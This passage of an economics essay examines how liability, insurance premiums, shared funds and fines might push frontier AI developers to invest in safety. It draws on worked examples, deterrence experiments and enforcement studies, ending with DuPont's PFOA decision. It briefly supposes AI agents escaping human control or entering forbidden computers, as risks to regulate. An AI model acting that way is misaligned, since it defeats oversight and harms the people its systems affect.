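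A developer can also lose its value because of another company's mistake. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic can't reduce that part of the risk by making its own models safer. If its managers thought a rival was likely to ruin the industry, they would expect to have less future profit to protect.

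A higher company value strengthens the incentive to buy precautions more than the incentive to delay a release. Monitoring staff cost about the same whether the company is worth $20 billion or $1 trillion, so the richer company will hire more of them. Delay, however, costs more as the company grows. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If a month's delay would cost 1 percent of the company's value, the owners gain only if it cuts the risk of losing everything by at least one percentage point, whatever the company is worth. A trillion-dollar developer may therefore employ many safety engineers and still refuse to postpone a launch.

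The amount a developer stands to lose also changes quickly. The Paypers reports that investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from up to $2 trillion in early October to as little as $1.1 trillion the next month. A developer whose shares were nearly worthless might even prefer a dangerous release, because shareholders would recover their money if it succeeded, while creditors and victims would bear most of the loss if it ended in disaster. A leading developer has such large computing bills that it could get into that position if its revenue stopped growing.

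### What if the developer expects a rescue?

A developer may hope that the government will help after a disaster. Trout calls this charity hazard and lists it separately from judgment-proofness, though both limit what the company expects to lose. A developer that could pay the full $100 billion, but saw a 50% chance that taxpayers would pay it instead, would cut its safety spending from $230 million to $161 million. A developer with $20 billion to lose that saw the same chance of keeping it would spend nothing on safety.

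How a government rescue affects the developer's reason to be careful depends on whom it rescues. If the government compensates the victims only after the shareholders have lost everything, the developer has as much reason to be careful as before, but paying the developer's bills and letting shareholders keep their shares weakens the threat of liability. A government could promise never to rescue shareholders, but it might find that promise hard to keep.

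There would be real arguments for breaking a promise not to rescue a failing developer. Friedman suggests that it might be better to keep the developer in business if it were close to a major safety breakthrough, or if less scrupulous companies might otherwise acquire its staff and technology. Its failure would also hurt other businesses. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and Amazon is also its lender, cloud supplier and customer. A developer that knows this has some reason to expect help, though we can only guess how much weight its managers give to that possibility.

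This problem affects yearly charges less, because the developer pays them before anyone needs rescuing. A government could still waive the charge for a struggling company, but that would remove the incentive when the company had the least to lose.

### Making other developers pay the rest

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. He models the arrangement on American state guaranty funds, through which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer is. Developers are now in a race, and each fears that a careful company will fall behind. Friedman hopes that if they might have to pay for each other's disasters, they would watch each other, share safety tools and agree on common precautions.

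A developer might take more risks if its rivals share the cost. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the rivals pay nothing until the company at fault has used up its own money. The worked example supports this answer. If five developers have $20 billion each and one of them causes the $100 billion disaster, it loses its $20 billion and the other four pay $20 billion each. The victims are fully compensated, and the developer at fault loses exactly as much as it would have without the scheme.

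For the same reason, the scheme does not increase that developer's own incentive to be careful. It still spends $69 million a year and accepts a 0.5 percent risk unless its rivals pressure or help it to do more. If all four rivals worked with it, the group would have the full $100 billion at stake and would want it to spend $230 million. If only one did, the pair would have $40 billion at stake and would want it to spend about $139 million.

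This leaves room for free-riding, in which a company benefits from the others' efforts without contributing. Suppose three rivals have agreed to help pay for the developer's precautions and the fourth is deciding whether to join:

- If it stays out, the other three raise the developer's safety spending to about $208 million. The fourth rival's expected share of a disaster is then $25 million a year.
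- If it joins, spending rises to $230 million and its expected share falls to $20 million, but it also has to contribute about $20 million a year to the precautions.

Joining the agreement would cost the developer about $40 million, compared with $25 million for staying out, so it stays out. Each of the other three would have the same reason to leave, and the agreement might collapse.

Companies may also free-ride when it comes to inspecting rivals, since every company benefits if one of them finds the fault. A binding contract could solve this, and there are few enough frontier developers that they might be able to negotiate one. Friedman suggests inter-firm safety agreements, outside audits and a mutual insurance company owned by the developers, with an antitrust exemption if necessary. But companies that compete for customers may not want to show each other their unreleased models. A law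 requiring them all to accept common audits would deal with free-riding more directly than making them share the bill.

Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to each developer's risk, measured by computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI products, but these mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its monitoring staff would owe the same share as before, so the charge would not reflect the change in risk. A better formula would need evidence about each company's precautions, which regulators and insurers also lack.

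One disaster could also bankrupt the whole industry. In the example, the four developers not at fault lose everything they have, and each developer has a 2 percent chance of losing everything this way in any year. A cap on each company's share would prevent that but leave some victims unpaid. For a loss on the scale of the pandemic, even several companies worth over $1 trillion each might not be able to cover it together.

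### Charging more for ordinary accidents

A developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe can usually pay for smaller accidents. Chen et al. build on this in a model of AI products that can cause ordinary failures and, rarely, harm too large for full liability to be practical. In the model, companies choose how much autonomy to give the AI and how much safety research to do. Making them pay more than the actual harm from ordinary failures can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if it discourages some of that research.

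An example with invented figures shows how this can work. Suppose a developer with $20 billion to lose could earn another $60 million a year by letting its agent act without human approval. The change would cause $30 million a year in ordinary accidents. It would also add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, which is another $100 million a year in expected harm. The developer counts only $20 million of that, because it can lose at most $20 billion. Its expected liability is $50 million, less than the $60 million it would gain, so it stops requiring approval. If courts awarded one and a half times the harm in ordinary accidents, its expected liability would rise to $65 million and it would keep the requirement.

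The extra damages work here because more autonomy increases both small accidents and disasters. Where the two are unrelated, a company whose software often makes small errors but could never cause a disaster would pay the same extra damages, and might withdraw a useful product. The punitive damages that Weil proposes for near-catastrophes would be more selective.

Higher damages for ordinary accidents also do not encourage research that prevents only disasters. Suppose the same developer could spend $50 million a year on better ways to contain an agent that has escaped human control, and this would cut the yearly risk of the $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Society would save an expected $100 million a year, but the developer would save only $20 million, so it would not do the research. Doubling or tripling the damages for ordinary accidents would not change this, because the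 research prevents none of them. Chen et al. find that liability cannot produce the ideal outcome when research targets extreme risk, and that rules limiting the risk directly can do better.

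## Does a rare penalty influence decisions before it has ever been imposed?

A developer with enough money to pay for a disaster may still misjudge how likely one is, or know the odds and ignore them when it sets its safety budget. In the $100 billion example, the ideal safety budget is $230 million a year. A developer that acts as if a disaster were a quarter as likely as it is spends about $92 million, and its yearly risk is four times what it would be with the ideal budget.

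| Probability the developer acts on | Safety spending a year | True yearly risk | Total cost to society a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the true probability | $369 million | 0.025 percent | $394 million |
| The true probability | $230 million | 0.1 percent | $330 million |
| Half the true probability | $161 million | 0.2 percent | $361 million |
| A quarter of the true probability | $92 million | 0.4 percent | $492 million |
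| A tenth of the true probability, or less | Nothing | 1 percent | $1 billion |

Overestimating the risk costs society less than underestimating it. An overestimate by a factor of four adds about $60 million a year to the total cost, while an underestimate by the same factor adds about $160 million.

Suppose developers act as if a disaster were only a quarter as likely as it really is. A court that knew this could restore the ideal level of safety spending by awarding $400 billion for a disaster that causes $100 billion in harm, but even Anthropic could not pay that much from its liquid assets. Underestimating the risk also further reduces safety spending by developers with limited assets. A developer with only $20 billion to lose spends $69 million on safety if it judges the risk correctly, and nothing if it acts on a quarter of the true probability.

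### Rare events, experienced and described

People tend to give a rare event too little weight if they have learned about it from experience, and often too much if they have read a description of it. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the usual experiment, in which people see two buttons on a computer screen, each of which pays out according to odds they do not know. In some versions they can try both buttons for free before making one choice that counts, and in others every click counts. Researchers compare their choices with those of people who read the payoffs and probabilities beforehand.

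*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* gives a simple example. One option pays £1 for certain and the other has a 10 percent chance of paying £10, so both are worth £1 on average. Most people who read this description take the gamble, but most people who learn the odds by clicking on the options prefer the certain pound. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, explains why readers take the gamble by assuming that people treat small probabilities as if they were larger. For the same reason, a small chance of a large loss looks very unattractive to people who read a description of it.

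The same split may occur outside the laboratory. Parents who read about a vaccine's rare side effect may overestimate its probability and refuse the vaccine, while doctors who rely on their own experience of vaccinating patients may underestimate it, according to *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*.

One explanation for the neglect of rare events is that people decide by recalling a few past occasions. If someone recalls five past violations and inspectors catch one violation in 20, there is a 77 percent chance that none of the five led to a fine. If inspectors catch one in two, that chance is 3 percent.

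People also give extra weight to extreme outcomes, which should make a catastrophic penalty more influential. In the experiment reported in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people underweighted a rare outcome less when it was also extreme, but rarity had a considerably larger effect. However, rarity does not fully explain the gap between choices based on experience and those based on description. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) gave people gambles with two equally likely outcomes. Those who learned from experience took more risks over gains than over losses, the reverse of the usual pattern with described gambles. This suggests that frequent losses can make people cautious.

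Executives at AI developers have read about catastrophic damages but have never seen a developer pay them. If they relied only on what they had read, they would probably give such damages too much weight. But descriptions in laboratory experiments include the odds, and nobody can tell executives the true probability of a catastrophic AI failure. Executives also learn from every release that goes well, and even a careless developer can expect many of those. They may therefore think about catastrophic damages most just after a new liability law passes or a disaster makes the news, and less after each uneventful release.

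### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

Kinneret Teodorescu of the Technion, an Israeli university, and her colleagues (2021) compared people who faced frequent checks and small fines with people who faced rare checks and large fines, in four studies with 816 students and online workers. According to Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, participants had many opportunities to earn extra money by reporting a false result. In the first stage, nobody checked their answers. In the second, the experimenters said they would check a random sample and fine each false answer they found.

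Both groups faced the same expected fine, but one faced frequent small fines and the other rare large ones. In an invented example, a 50 percent chance of a $1 fine and a 5 percent chance of a $10 fine both cost a cheater an average of 50 cents per false report. Becker's risk-neutral offender would treat them alike, but in all four studies frequent small fines reduced cheating more. The difference was largest among people who had cheated most when nobody was checking. It was also larger when the rare checks were rarer, and it disappeared when both groups faced moderate chances of a check. Technion Canada reports that where enforcers catch fewer than 10 percent of violations, raising that share by a few percentage points can drastically reduce violations.

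Teodorescu's team also told some participants the size of the fine in advance but not how often the team would check. Frequent small fines still worked better than rare heavy ones. These participants were in a fairly similar position to a developer that can read the maximum fine in a statute but has to guess how often the regulator will investigate. The researchers think people soon forget the threat of a heavy fine because most of the violations they remember went unpunished.

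Perhaps a large fine could make up for this by signalling that the authorities are serious and will be watching. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested this idea in *Opening the Black Box* with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take money meant for the German Red Cross. That member knew the sanction but not the chance of detection, which another member had chosen. With the largest sanction, taking the money paid off on average only if the chance of detection was below about 44 percent.

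When a participant had chosen the sanction, higher sanctions came with more detection. But the would-be takers' average estimate of the chance of detection hardly changed with the size of the sanction. If executives reason the same way, raising the maximum fine for unsafe AI development will not persuade them that they are also more likely to be caught.

Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that raising the fine deterred violations more than raising the chance of inspection, the opposite of Teodorescu's result. In each of 30 rounds, 139 students at the University of Queensland chose between paying to comply with a regulation and risking an inspection and a fine. Friesen told them the odds, and the two kinds of increase raised the expected penalty equally. A separate test showed that 83 percent of the students were risk-averse, meaning that they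 would accept a lower average payoff to avoid uncertainty. A risk-averse person dislikes a one-in-ten chance of a $100 fine more than a certain $10 fine, so the result agrees with Becker's theory.

Friesen's students were told the odds and penalties, while Teodorescu's participants learned them mostly from experience, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Responses may also depend on who is deciding. In an earlier experiment on antitrust violations that Friesen discusses, students responded more to an increase in the size of the fine and prisoners more to an increase in its likelihood, although a test of their attitudes to risk found no difference between the groups. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2023) call the evidence on the question mixed.

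A developer's situation resembles Friesen's experiment if its lawyers can estimate the odds of a penalty, and Teodorescu's if its managers rely on their own experience. Lawyers may be able to estimate the odds of a fine with a long enforcement record, but they have no such record for damages after an unprecedented disaster. Risk aversion is also a weaker reason to expect large penalties to work on companies, since Trout treats companies as typically risk-neutral. An individual manager who could lose a job and a reputation may still be risk-averse.

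### What drivers did after a speeding ticket

Laboratory fines are small and the experiments are short, but speed cameras let researchers follow the same drivers for years. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used records of more than a million cars from cameras in Říčany, a town outside Prague. The cameras recorded every ride, including those within the speed limit, so the researchers could see how drivers behaved whether or not they were caught.

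The police issued a ticket only if a car was at least 14 km/h above the limit, and drivers did not know this threshold. Dušek and Traxler compared cars just below it with cars just above it, which were otherwise much alike. After a ticket, the share of rides above the speed limit fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the chance of getting another ticket fell by 70 percent. Ticketed drivers also slowed down near the other cameras and showed no sign of speeding elsewhere to compensate.

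At a second threshold, the fine rose from about $40 to $85. On average, the higher fine had no statistically significant additional effect. It made a difference only in conditions that favoured speeding, where driving is most aggressive. Dušek and Traxler conclude that a ticket convinces drivers that the authorities enforce the speed limit, but that drivers pay little attention to the exact threshold or amount.

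In the camera records from 2014 to 2018, 13.5 percent of rides were above the limit and 0.3 percent led to a ticket, so the police ticketed roughly one speeding ride in 45. The fines were modest and drivers seldom received them, but receiving one had a large effect that showed no sign of fading after two years. This counts against the idea that people soon forget punishment, at least when they have received it themselves. Teodorescu's explanation, however, concerns a threatened fine that most people had seldom or never paid.

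If developers respond as drivers do, the first fine for skipping a safety test could influence them much more than doubling the amount would. Damages for a catastrophe cannot provide a similar early warning, because they are awarded only after the disaster. But the fines in Říčany were trivial and did not affect insurance premiums or driving licences, so the study cannot show how people respond when a penalty increases from an amount they can ignore to one that would ruin them.

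### Does punishment have to be swift?

Damages usually arrive years after the decision that caused the harm, so their effect may also depend on how people respond to delay. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) reports a survey of economists and criminologists who study crime. Of those surveyed, 48 percent thought the swiftness of punishment played a major role in deterrence and another 24 percent thought it played at least a minor one, but 35 percent knew of no evidence on the question.

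Speed-camera tickets provide some evidence on whether delay weakens a penalty's effect. When the camera system began, administrative problems delayed some tickets by up to three months. Researchers later used software to randomise the order in which officials processed another 11,250 tickets, so that some went out within four days and others after two to four weeks. Receiving a ticket reduced the likelihood of speeding by 34 to 44 percent, and the size of the reduction did not reliably depend on how quickly the ticket was sent. Experts had predicted that delay would make the reduction smaller.

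When a speeding ticket went out at least four weeks late, the share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7 to 9 percent. Dušek and Traxler suggest that a late ticket makes the authority look ineffective, so drivers worry less about the consequences of not paying. Delay also prolongs the speeding itself, because drivers continue to speed until the ticket arrives. Similarly, a developer fined three years after skipping a test might by then have released several more systems without testing them.

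These results are weak evidence about lawsuits. A delay of three months is short compared with the years or decades that some cases take. The driver who pays a delayed ticket is also usually the person who was speeding, whereas the executives who approved a release may have left the developer by the time a court awards damages against it.

Hawaii's HOPE programme promised people on probation an immediate sanction for each violation, such as a failed urine test. The first evaluation, by Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman in 2009, was encouraging, and many readers took it as evidence that swift punishment works. But HOPE changed the severity, certainty and speed of punishment together, as Dušek and Traxler point out, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Later trials of swift and certain sanctions, including a replication at several sites, did not reproduce the Hawaiian results.

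A sound theoretical argument supports programmes like HOPE. In *The dynamics of deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) show that more certain punishment can lead to less punishment overall, by moving a group from widespread violation to widespread compliance. Suppose a regulator can investigate only one AI developer a year. If five developers break a rule, each has a 20 percent chance of being investigated. If only one breaks it and the regulator knows which, that developer is certain to be investigated. Each developer's choice might therefore depend on what the others do, so either widespread compliance or widespread violation could persist.

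The failed replications give reason to doubt that frequent sanctions will work everywhere. Such sanctions need officials who carry them out reliably and people who can change their behaviour. A probationer with an addiction may find it harder to change than a driver does, and a developer may not know how to make a particular failure less likely. The replications do not contradict the results on speeding or cheating, where people could easily comply.

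### What managers gain and lose

Even a manager who knows the true probability may not act on it, because the manager's interests differ from the company's. A chief executive whose company owes $100 billion might lose their job, their reputation and some shares, but would not have to pay the $100 billion.

Short tenure can reduce the incentive further when a precaution takes years to pay for itself. Suppose a containment system costs $200 million now and lowers the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points for ten years. It saves $50 million a year in expected damages, or $500 million in total. A manager who expects to leave in three years, and cares only about the savings before then, counts $150 million and rejects the system. A manager who counts all ten years but discounts future money at 25 percent a year also rejects it, because the savings are worth about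 $179 million today.

Replacing damages with an insurance premium does not solve this problem. If the system reduced the premium by $50 million a year, the departing manager would still count only $150 million in savings. But a premium makes the saving visible while the manager is there, which matters if their bonus depends on yearly or quarterly profit.

In the original example, the developer can spend $230 million a year on precautions. Under liability, that spending lowers reported profit by the same amount in every year without a disaster. A manager who spent nothing on precautions for five years would report $1.15 billion more in total profit and have about a 95 percent chance of leaving before a disaster happened. Under a yearly charge equal to the expected harm, the precautions would cut the charge from $1 billion to $100 million. Reported profit would rise by $670 million that year,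 so even a manager who thought only about the next bonus would want the precautions.

Accounting rules widen the difference between penalties for rare disasters and more routine costs. Under American rules, a company records a loss from a legal claim only once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is reasonably possible but not probable, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts. A company cannot record a loss from a disaster that has not happened, however likely the disaster is. By contrast, it records insurance premiums as an expense in the period they cover, and it usually records a fine for a skipped test soon after the regulator imposes it.

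The accounting rule can keep a large expected loss out of reported profit even after a disaster. Suppose victims sue for $100 billion and the developer's lawyers give them a 40 percent chance of winning. The expected loss is $40 billion, but the developer would probably record nothing that year because it does not consider the loss probable. Investors can still learn of the danger from the news and sell their shares. The rule matters most inside the company before a disaster, when managers compare budgets and calculate bonuses.

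These pressures are weaker for founders who intend to stay. Anthropic's co-founders own such a large stake that they would lose a great deal if the company's value fell ten years from now. But founders may still misjudge the risk. Trout expects overconfidence and availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. Founders' own experience may also make failure seem less likely than it is, because they reached their position by taking risks that paid off.

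### The fear of falling behind

A developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival within weeks. Executives have seen this happen, or believe they have, but none has seen a court award catastrophic damages against an AI company. Trout describes a race for market share that companies see as a matter of survival, and argues that the race distorts how they divide research spending.

Suppose another month of testing would reduce the chance of the $100 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The testing would save $200 million in expected damages, and the delay would cost the developer $100 million in sales. A developer that estimated both amounts correctly would run the tests. A developer that thought the disaster was only a quarter as likely as it really was would count just $50 million of the savings and release the system at once. Even a developer that underestimated the probability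 only slightly might skip the tests if fear of its rival also made it overestimate the lost sales.

Two kinds of penalty imposed before any harm occurs could change this decision. If the developer's insurance premium fell by $200 million after the tests, managers would have a visible saving to weigh against the lost sales. A rule requiring every developer to run the tests, with a fine large enough to make them comply, would reduce the lost sales because rivals would have to wait too. Strict liability also applies to every rival, but each decides whether to wait based on its own view of the risk. A careful developer may therefore lose customers to a careless one long before a court holds the careless one responsible.

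Competition can also lead a developer to underestimate the cost of an accident. If executives believe that a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, they may reason that holding back would not prevent a disaster. The developer would still owe the same damages if its own system caused one, but its executives could find that possibility easier to ignore.

### From students and drivers to company boards

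Most of this evidence comes from individuals who made simple choices with small amounts of their own money. A large AI developer has lawyers who read new statutes and risk officers who prepare scenarios, and its directors can ask for advice from both. It can keep written records of near misses instead of relying on one executive's memory, and it can learn from a penalty imposed on a rival. Its board can therefore decide from a description of a penalty rather than from experience of one, and give a rare penalty more weight than a student or driver would.

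Lawyers and risk officers still need a probability. If a risk officer estimates the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.25 percent when it is really 1 percent, a board that follows the advice will spend $92 million on safety instead of $230 million. Years without a disaster would do little to reveal the error. The survey on delayed tickets shows that specialists can share a reasonable belief about deterrence that later fails a test, and AI developers have fewer cases to learn from than criminologists do.

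The experiments also apply better to some penalties than to others. Teodorescu's participants knew they were cheating, and most of the drivers who broke the speed limit knew they were doing so. A developer that deliberately skips a required test is in a similar position, so the results are useful for designing conduct penalties. They suggest that a regulator with a fixed budget should usually prefer a moderate chance of a modest fine to a tiny chance of an enormous one. This agrees with at least one study of companies, *Regulation enforcement*, in which mines became safer only once inspections increased as well as penalties.

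A developer that might owe damages for an accident, by contrast, may have broken no rule and may sincerely believe that its system is safe. It cannot learn about the penalty through a series of small fines, because it owes nothing until the harm occurs. The evidence on individuals gives good reason to doubt that such a developer will respond fully to the expected damages, but it does not show how large the shortfall would be. The worked example's figure of a quarter is an assumption, and a board unusually worried about lawsuits could respond too strongly.

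## How have companies in other industries responded to inspections, fines and liability?

Companies change their behaviour when regulators inspect and fine them. Several of the better economic studies of American workplaces and factories found fewer injuries or violations after enforcement, though reviews of the wider research are much less encouraging. There is less evidence on liability because researchers seldom find similar companies that face different liability rules.

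### Inspections and press releases

California's workplace safety agency chooses some employers for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Because the selection was random, any later difference in injuries probably came from the inspections. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no loss of jobs, wages or sales.

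Few studies of enforcement have such a convincing design. The study's main limitation is that an inspection combines a visit from an expert, a list of hazards to fix and the threat of a fine, so the result doesn't show how much the fine contributed. The expert's advice may matter less at an AI developer, where an inspector could easily know less about the dangers than the staff.

The result is also relevant to continuing charges, because American employers generally cover workers' compensation through insurance, so injuries were already costing many of them money before the inspectors arrived. Employers had still not prevented some injuries that an inspection could prevent without visible damage to the business. But Levine and colleagues did not establish the cost of each precaution, and some employers may have had sound reasons for not taking them earlier.

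A regulator can also make one company's fine known to others. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about facilities it had fined for breaking safety rules. The threshold for a press release was a fine of $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine. A facility fined $41,000 pays almost the same as one fined $39,000, but neighbours are likely to read only about the larger fine.

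After a press release, compliance at other facilities improved by 73 percent and their workers suffered fewer injuries, according to JLC's *Study*, a trade-press report. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. He finds signs that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

Johnson's result suggests that companies can learn from a penalty imposed on another company, which matters for AI because there are so few developers to punish. Skilled AI researchers can also change employers easily, so a developer might well fear their reaction to a published violation. But OSHA's press releases described dangers to the workers themselves, and an AI developer's staff might react less strongly to a danger that falls mainly on people outside the company. The effect could also weaken if such announcements became routine.

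### Fines for pollution

Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution at American pulp and paper mills reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction came from the regulator's reputation, as mills that had not been fined saw that the state was willing to fine and became more careful. Similarly, a first speeding ticket persuaded the Czech drivers that the police enforced the limit.

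The two-thirds reduction is large in relative terms, but violations were already uncommon. About 98 percent of mills met the limit on suspended solids, one of the main pollutants. If 2 percent were breaking a limit, a two-thirds reduction would leave about 0.7 percent. Regulators also choose when to fine, so a state that fines a mill may be getting stricter in other ways at the same time, and a statistical study can only partly separate the effect of the fine from the effect of those other changes.

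Enforcement has also led mills already within the limits to cut their pollution further. A mill's discharges vary from day to day, so one that aims exactly at the limit will sometimes exceed it by accident unless it keeps a margin. An AI developer might keep a similar margin if it were fined based on a measured result that it cannot fully control, such as how often its agent enters forbidden computers during an inspector's trials. It would have no reason to do so if it were fined only for skipping a safety test.

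Air pollution rules in the United States add another element, which is escalation. Under the Clean Air Act, regulators can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations a high-priority violator, and it then faces closer scrutiny and larger fines until it deals with the problem. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this matters. They built a model in which each plant decides when to invest in pollution controls, taking future fines into account, and fitted it to records that covered 107,705 plants, by Figueiredo's count in *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?*

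Using the model, they then predicted that without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if plants paid the same total in fines. Keeping damage at its current level would require raising fines by 519 percent, to about six times what they are now. Escalation works with lower fines because plants that have not yet fixed their problems face the heaviest penalties. Such a plant saves a great deal by investing, since the investment gets it off the list.

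These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on how well the model describes managers who plan ahead. No regulator has tested this by removing escalation. If the model is roughly right, companies spend money now to avoid heavier fines later, so a penalty can influence them before they have paid it. The plants get a warning first, and a developer that repeatedly skips safety tests could get similar warnings, but escalation cannot help if the developer's first serious violation causes the disaster.

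### The wider research on corporate penalties

These successes are not typical of the research as a whole. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review for the Campbell Collaboration research network, covers the studies its team could find up to the summer of 2012. The strongest claim in Simon Goudie's summary of the review is that regulation has a small but consistent deterrent effect on offending by individuals.

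*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later paper by some of the same researchers, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. It divided the estimates into those for laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of treatments. Among the treatments used alone, regulatory policy had a statistically significant effect, but laws and punitive sanctions did not.

An average can hide differences between good and bad programmes. The studies covered many kinds of offence, and Schell-Busey and colleagues criticise researchers for defining "corporate crime" inconsistently. Large fines that nobody expects to pay may lower the average effect of punitive sanctions, even if well-enforced fines deter offences. A real effect may also fail to reach statistical significance when there are few studies or the data are poor. The later estimates by Johnson and by Blundell and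 colleagues used better comparisons or more detailed models than many older studies.

Still, the reviews are a good reason not to treat the largest effects as typical. Violations fell by two-thirds in one industry, where the regulator could measure pollution and was prepared to fine. A new AI agency would start without a reputation for enforcement. The reviews are also consistent with the Red Cross donation experiment, in which a larger sanction hardly changed people's estimates of the chance of being caught.

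### DuPont decides not to cut its emissions

Companies seldom leave a record of how they weighed a possible lawsuit against the cost of a precaution. DuPont, the American chemical company, is an exception because victims' lawyers obtained thousands of its internal documents. Shapira and Zingales (2026) used these documents in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to reconstruct a decision the company made in 1984.

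DuPont made Teflon, the non-stick coating, with a toxic chemical called PFOA. By 1984 the company knew that PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. It then learned that the chemical had reached the drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. Executives considered whether to stop using PFOA, install equipment to burn off the emissions, or continue as before. The legal and medical departments favoured stopping, but the executives continued as before and later more than doubled production.

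Shapira and Zingales estimated what each option was worth in 1984, converting later sums to their value at that time.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Future profits from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of burning off the emissions | $18.8 million |
| Harm to health near the plant, on cautious assumptions | $369 million |
| Penalties DuPont later paid | About $100 million |

Buying the equipment was clearly worthwhile for society, since it cost about a twentieth as much as the harm. Whether it was worthwhile for DuPont's shareholders depended on the chance that the company would be held liable. Spending about $19 million to avoid $100 million in penalties pays only if that chance is above about 19 percent. Below that, a company that cared only about its profits would keep polluting.

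The $100 million figure is low because the penalties came so late. Between 1997 and 2017, DuPont agreed to pay at least $1.14 billion in settlements, fines and health monitoring, including $670 million in 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these sums at 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. If the same $1.14 billion had been due in 1984, the equipment would have been worth buying at any probability of having to pay above about 1.6 percent.

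With a delay that long, the developer in the $100 billion example would also spend nothing on safety, because damages due in 33 years, discounted at 9.8 percent a year, would be worth only $4.6 billion today. Shapira and Zingales propose changing the rules on interest for the period before a judgment, so that defendants profit less from waiting.

They also argue that DuPont's executives could reasonably have put the chance of liability below 19 percent. In their account, the victims won after four unlikely events:

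- A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case.
- DuPont staff discussed PFOA frankly in emails, not realising that the other side could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The victims' lawyers spent $70 million of a settlement on paying residents to take part in a health study, which linked PFOA to six diseases.

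If each event had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time. This calculation probably understates the chance of liability, because it counts only one way the case could have reached court. Another lawyer, another leaked document or another state's courts might also have brought it there. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind. They also leave damage to DuPont's reputation out of the 19 percent figure, which would be lower if they included it. The case is also subject to selection bias, because a company that had bought the equipment would never have appeared in court and would have left no such documents.

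The case nevertheless counts against the idea that company boards will act on a rare penalty because specialists advise them to. DuPont insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they were well aware of the danger of a lawsuit. The threat did not deter DuPont because the payment was distant and uncertain, while the profit was immediate. Even certain liability would not have justified stopping production, since $100 million in penalties was less than a tenth of the profits at stake. Similarly, modest expected damages may justify an AI developer's spending on a cheap safeguard but not a delayed release.

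Conduct penalties, such as fines for failing to report a risk, did no better. The federal law on toxic chemicals relied on companies to report the risks of their own products, which gave them a reason not to study those risks. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that reported late, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. That year DuPont's scientists asked for money to study exposure to PFOA, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." DuPont's first fine over PFOA, in 1997, was $200,000.

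By the time the news came out, the managers of the 1980s had died or retired, or the press did not cover their part in the decision. A sudden AI failure would differ in some ways, because people would notice it at once and might trace it within weeks. Shapira and Zingales expect reputation to work best where harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. The case is more like a slow or hidden AI harm, or the period before any failure, when only the developer knows its test results.

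### Aircraft and medical implants

Liability can also affect safety through people other than the defendant. In 1994 Congress exempted the makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared accidents before and after aircraft reached that age. The manufacturers could no longer change these aircraft, so any difference had to come from the owners and pilots.

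The end of aircraft manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution blog post by Tabarrok. Owners and pilots appear to have taken more care once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Economists use the term moral hazard for the opposite tendency, in which people take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

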